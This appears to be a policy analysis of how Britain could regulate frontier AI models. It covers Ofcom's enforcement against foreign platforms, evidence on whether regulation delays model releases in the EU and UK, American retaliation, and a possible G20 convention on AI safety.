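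Preston Byrne calls the outcome a defeat for Ofcom, and he is right so far about the money, but collecting fines was never the main purpose of the Act. *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in 4chan Case* (Tsai, 2026) quotes a report that four of the nine sites with unpaid fines had blocked British users, while three had changed nothing. Ofcom (2026) announced in September that it had fined another company, a pornography provider, £730,000 even though the company had introduced age checks. These changes leave people in Britain somewhat better protected, even from companies that will never pay.

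Blocking British users would be good enough if a chatbot encouraged teenagers to harm themselves. But it would not stop someone in another country from using a model to break into a British hospital's computer systems, and it might prevent the hospital's security staff from using the same model to find weaknesses first.

### Companies with business in Britain

Most frontier developers have more to lose in Britain than 4chan does. Griffiths expects larger firms to be more likely to pay, partly because they usually have British assets. Ofcom can ask a British court to confirm the debt and then send bailiffs. A court can also order customers who owe a company money to pay its creditor instead, which could be useful against a developer that bills thousands of British subscribers monthly.

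The largest platforms have fought Ofcom in British courts rather than ignoring it. Meta, X and TikTok challenged its demands for data about how they moderate content, and lost because they couldn't show that complying would take a disproportionate amount of work, according to Law360's *Meta, X, TikTok Lose Fight Over Ofcom Data Demands*. In October Meta was also disputing the use of worldwide revenue to calculate fines, according to Law360's report on the hearing, *Meta Challenges Ofcom's Worldwide Revenue Fine Formula*. X has begun sending Ofcom quarterly reports on suspected terror and hate content. Telecompaper's *Ofcom updates on X content monitoring and Grok investigation* says the first report showed faster reviews, although Ofcom still had concerns about how well X removed illegal material.

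In January 2026, days after Ofcom opened its investigation into Grok's sexualised images, X announced limits on the chatbot's editing of pictures of real people. Several other governments were also pressing the company, so the change can't be credited to Ofcom alone. Some of the limits applied only in countries where such images were illegal, which shows how easily a company can restrict a safeguard to the places that require it.

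These cases are good evidence that a large developer would answer a British demand for information about a product on sale in Britain, but weaker evidence that it would obey a demand to delay a launch, which could cost far more than compiling data. An American developer's British assets may also be small compared with a fine based on its worldwide turnover, since a London office may consist of a lease, some laptops and a bank account. The British subsidiary is a separate company, so a court couldn't simply take its property to pay the parent's fine.

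In practice, the threat of losing British customers would probably influence a foreign developer more than enforcement through the courts. It therefore matters what Britain would lose if a developer chose to leave the market rather than comply.

### Whether regulation delays new models

The best evidence is a study by the Centre for the Governance of AI, *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, which covers 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. The researchers compared each release's US date with its EU and British dates, then used public sources to judge the most likely reason for any difference.

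The companies delayed or withheld roughly 41 releases in the EU (11 per cent) and 26 in Britain (7 per cent). Meta did this most often, with about 26 per cent of its releases in the EU and 15 per cent in Britain. The delays mostly affected less important models. Britain never waited for the model that ranked highest at the time on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. The EU waited once, for 71 days, for the web version of Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus.

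Regulation seems to have caused most of the delays. The researchers tentatively blame it for 56 of the 68 cases (they appear to count a model twice if it was held back in both markets) and name other causes, such as a shortage of computing power or missing language support, for nine. Their judgements depend heavily on what companies chose to say in public, and a company that dislikes a law has a reason to blame it. Even if the researchers wrongly blamed regulation in a dozen cases, it would still account for well over half.

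This regulation was mainly data protection law, especially the rules on training models with personal data. The study found no strong evidence that the EU's AI Act had delayed anything, so the Act may not explain the four-point gap between Britain and the EU. Britain and the EU have similar data protection laws, but the researchers think the EU saw more delays because its regulators enforced those laws more aggressively and took longer to explain how they applied to language models.

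The study therefore can't show how much harm a British frontier AI law would do. The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models applied for only the last ten months of the period, and the Commission could not yet enforce them. But the study does suggest that uncertainty does a lot of harm. That is a reason to give officials short deadlines and publish guidance before any new duties start. A compulsory test needn't delay a British launch if it takes place while the developer prepares to launch in America.

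Delays also became less common over time. In the first five months of 2026 the four companies did not delay or withhold any public release in either market, although they offered several powerful models only to selected organisations. The researchers suggest that American national security concerns may now be the bigger obstacle, and cite the export controls on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models. Britain could lose access to a model because of such controls even if it had no AI rules of its own.

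### American retaliation and British leverage

A British law would also annoy the American government, which could respond by interrupting the institute's access. The White House request of September showed that it can do this without passing a law. It could also link AI to trade, as it did in December 2025, when it suspended a technology agreement with Britain during a wider trade dispute.

The GRANITE Act, which is before both the US House and Senate, and the HOMEFRONT Act, which is before the House, would remove the legal immunity that protected Ofcom from 4chan's lawsuit. Both bills target what supporters call foreign censorship. Whether they could affect an AI regulator would depend on their final wording and on what the regulator did. An order restricting what a chatbot may tell its users would be easier to portray as censorship than a test of whether a model can break into a network.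 Neither bill had become law by late October, when Preston Byrne was still urging Congress to pass GRANITE.

Britain is in a weak position for an open dispute with foreign developers. Smith argues that it depends on American and Chinese models. In Smith's example, researchers used OpenAI's tools to find a flaw in PHP, a programming language that experts believe runs 70 per cent of websites. Without access to the best models, British security teams would find such flaws later than attackers. Britain also accounts for only about 3 per cent of the world economy, so a developer could survive leaving the British market.

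A developer would still have little reason to give up British customers over a modest demand. Much of what a British law might require, such as safety assessments and incident reports, overlaps with what large developers already have to produce for the EU or California, so sending similar documents to the UK would take little extra work. Developers would have more reason to leave if Britain demanded something no other country requires, such as control over internal research.

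Besides access to its market, Britain has influence through the institute's expertise. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) describes Britain as a global leader in coordinating work on AI safety, less cautious than the EU but more willing than the United States to address risks. That reputation helps in negotiations, but threatening to withhold the institute's free tests would put little pressure on a developer, which could hire another tester. Together, expertise and market access probably give Britain enough leverage to obtain information and test models, but not to decide how an American company trains them.

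### The G20 and a convention

The American government could send inspectors to a data centre in Texas, and the Chinese government could send them to one in Hangzhou. An international agreement could have each government apply common rules to its own developers, and so deal with training and internal use in a way that a British Act can't. It would also reduce the risk that developers avoid countries with stricter rules. The United States and China both belong to the G20, a group of large economies that Britain will chair in 2027.

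Burnham wants the group to adopt a "Manchester Compact". It would call for incident reporting as well as the human control and independent checks in his four principles, according to EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026). Foreign Office minister Chris Elmore said in a written answer on 27 November that the government would give full details of its priorities for the presidency only after the Miami summit.

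Even a successful compact might not bind anyone, because the G20 works by consensus and its declarations are political promises that no court can enforce. Krasodomski (2026), in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, argues that Britain can lead but needs the support of both the United States and China. Butcher, however, expects Britain and the United States to clash over regulation, and reports that AI companies recently signed a self-regulation agreement in Washington called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Britain's own record is mixed, since in February 2025 it joined the United States in refusing to sign the Paris AI summit declaration.

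Besides targeted laws and a duty to prevent harm, the Commons committee thinks digital rights, new offences for misusing models and a convention on AI safety may be necessary. A convention is a treaty, so it would legally bind the countries that ratified it. The committee hasn't proposed detailed terms, but with its November report it published a call for evidence on how Britain could use its year chairing the G20 to get such a treaty agreed in 2027.

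That would be very fast. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which lets international inspectors visit chemical plants, came into force in 1997, five years after governments finished negotiating it. Britain, the United States and the EU signed a treaty on AI in 2024, but it concentrates on human rights and democracy and lets governments leave out national security activities. A convention on frontier models would need to settle which developers it covered and who could check what happened inside their data centres. Neither the United States nor China would readily let foreign inspectors into its most advanced laboratories.

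The committee wants domestic measures in the short and medium term, while the government will seek international agreement before it introduces dedicated AI legislation, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). American officials may be more willing to negotiate if Britain waits, because it won't be fining American companies during the talks. But waiting also lets any government that blocks an agreement delay British law, including rules on testing and incident reports for models sold in Britain, which Parliament could pass without other countries' consent. Any serious convention would require Britain to regulate Google DeepMind's research in London, so Parliament could start on that law now and find out which rules work before asking other countries to adopt them.
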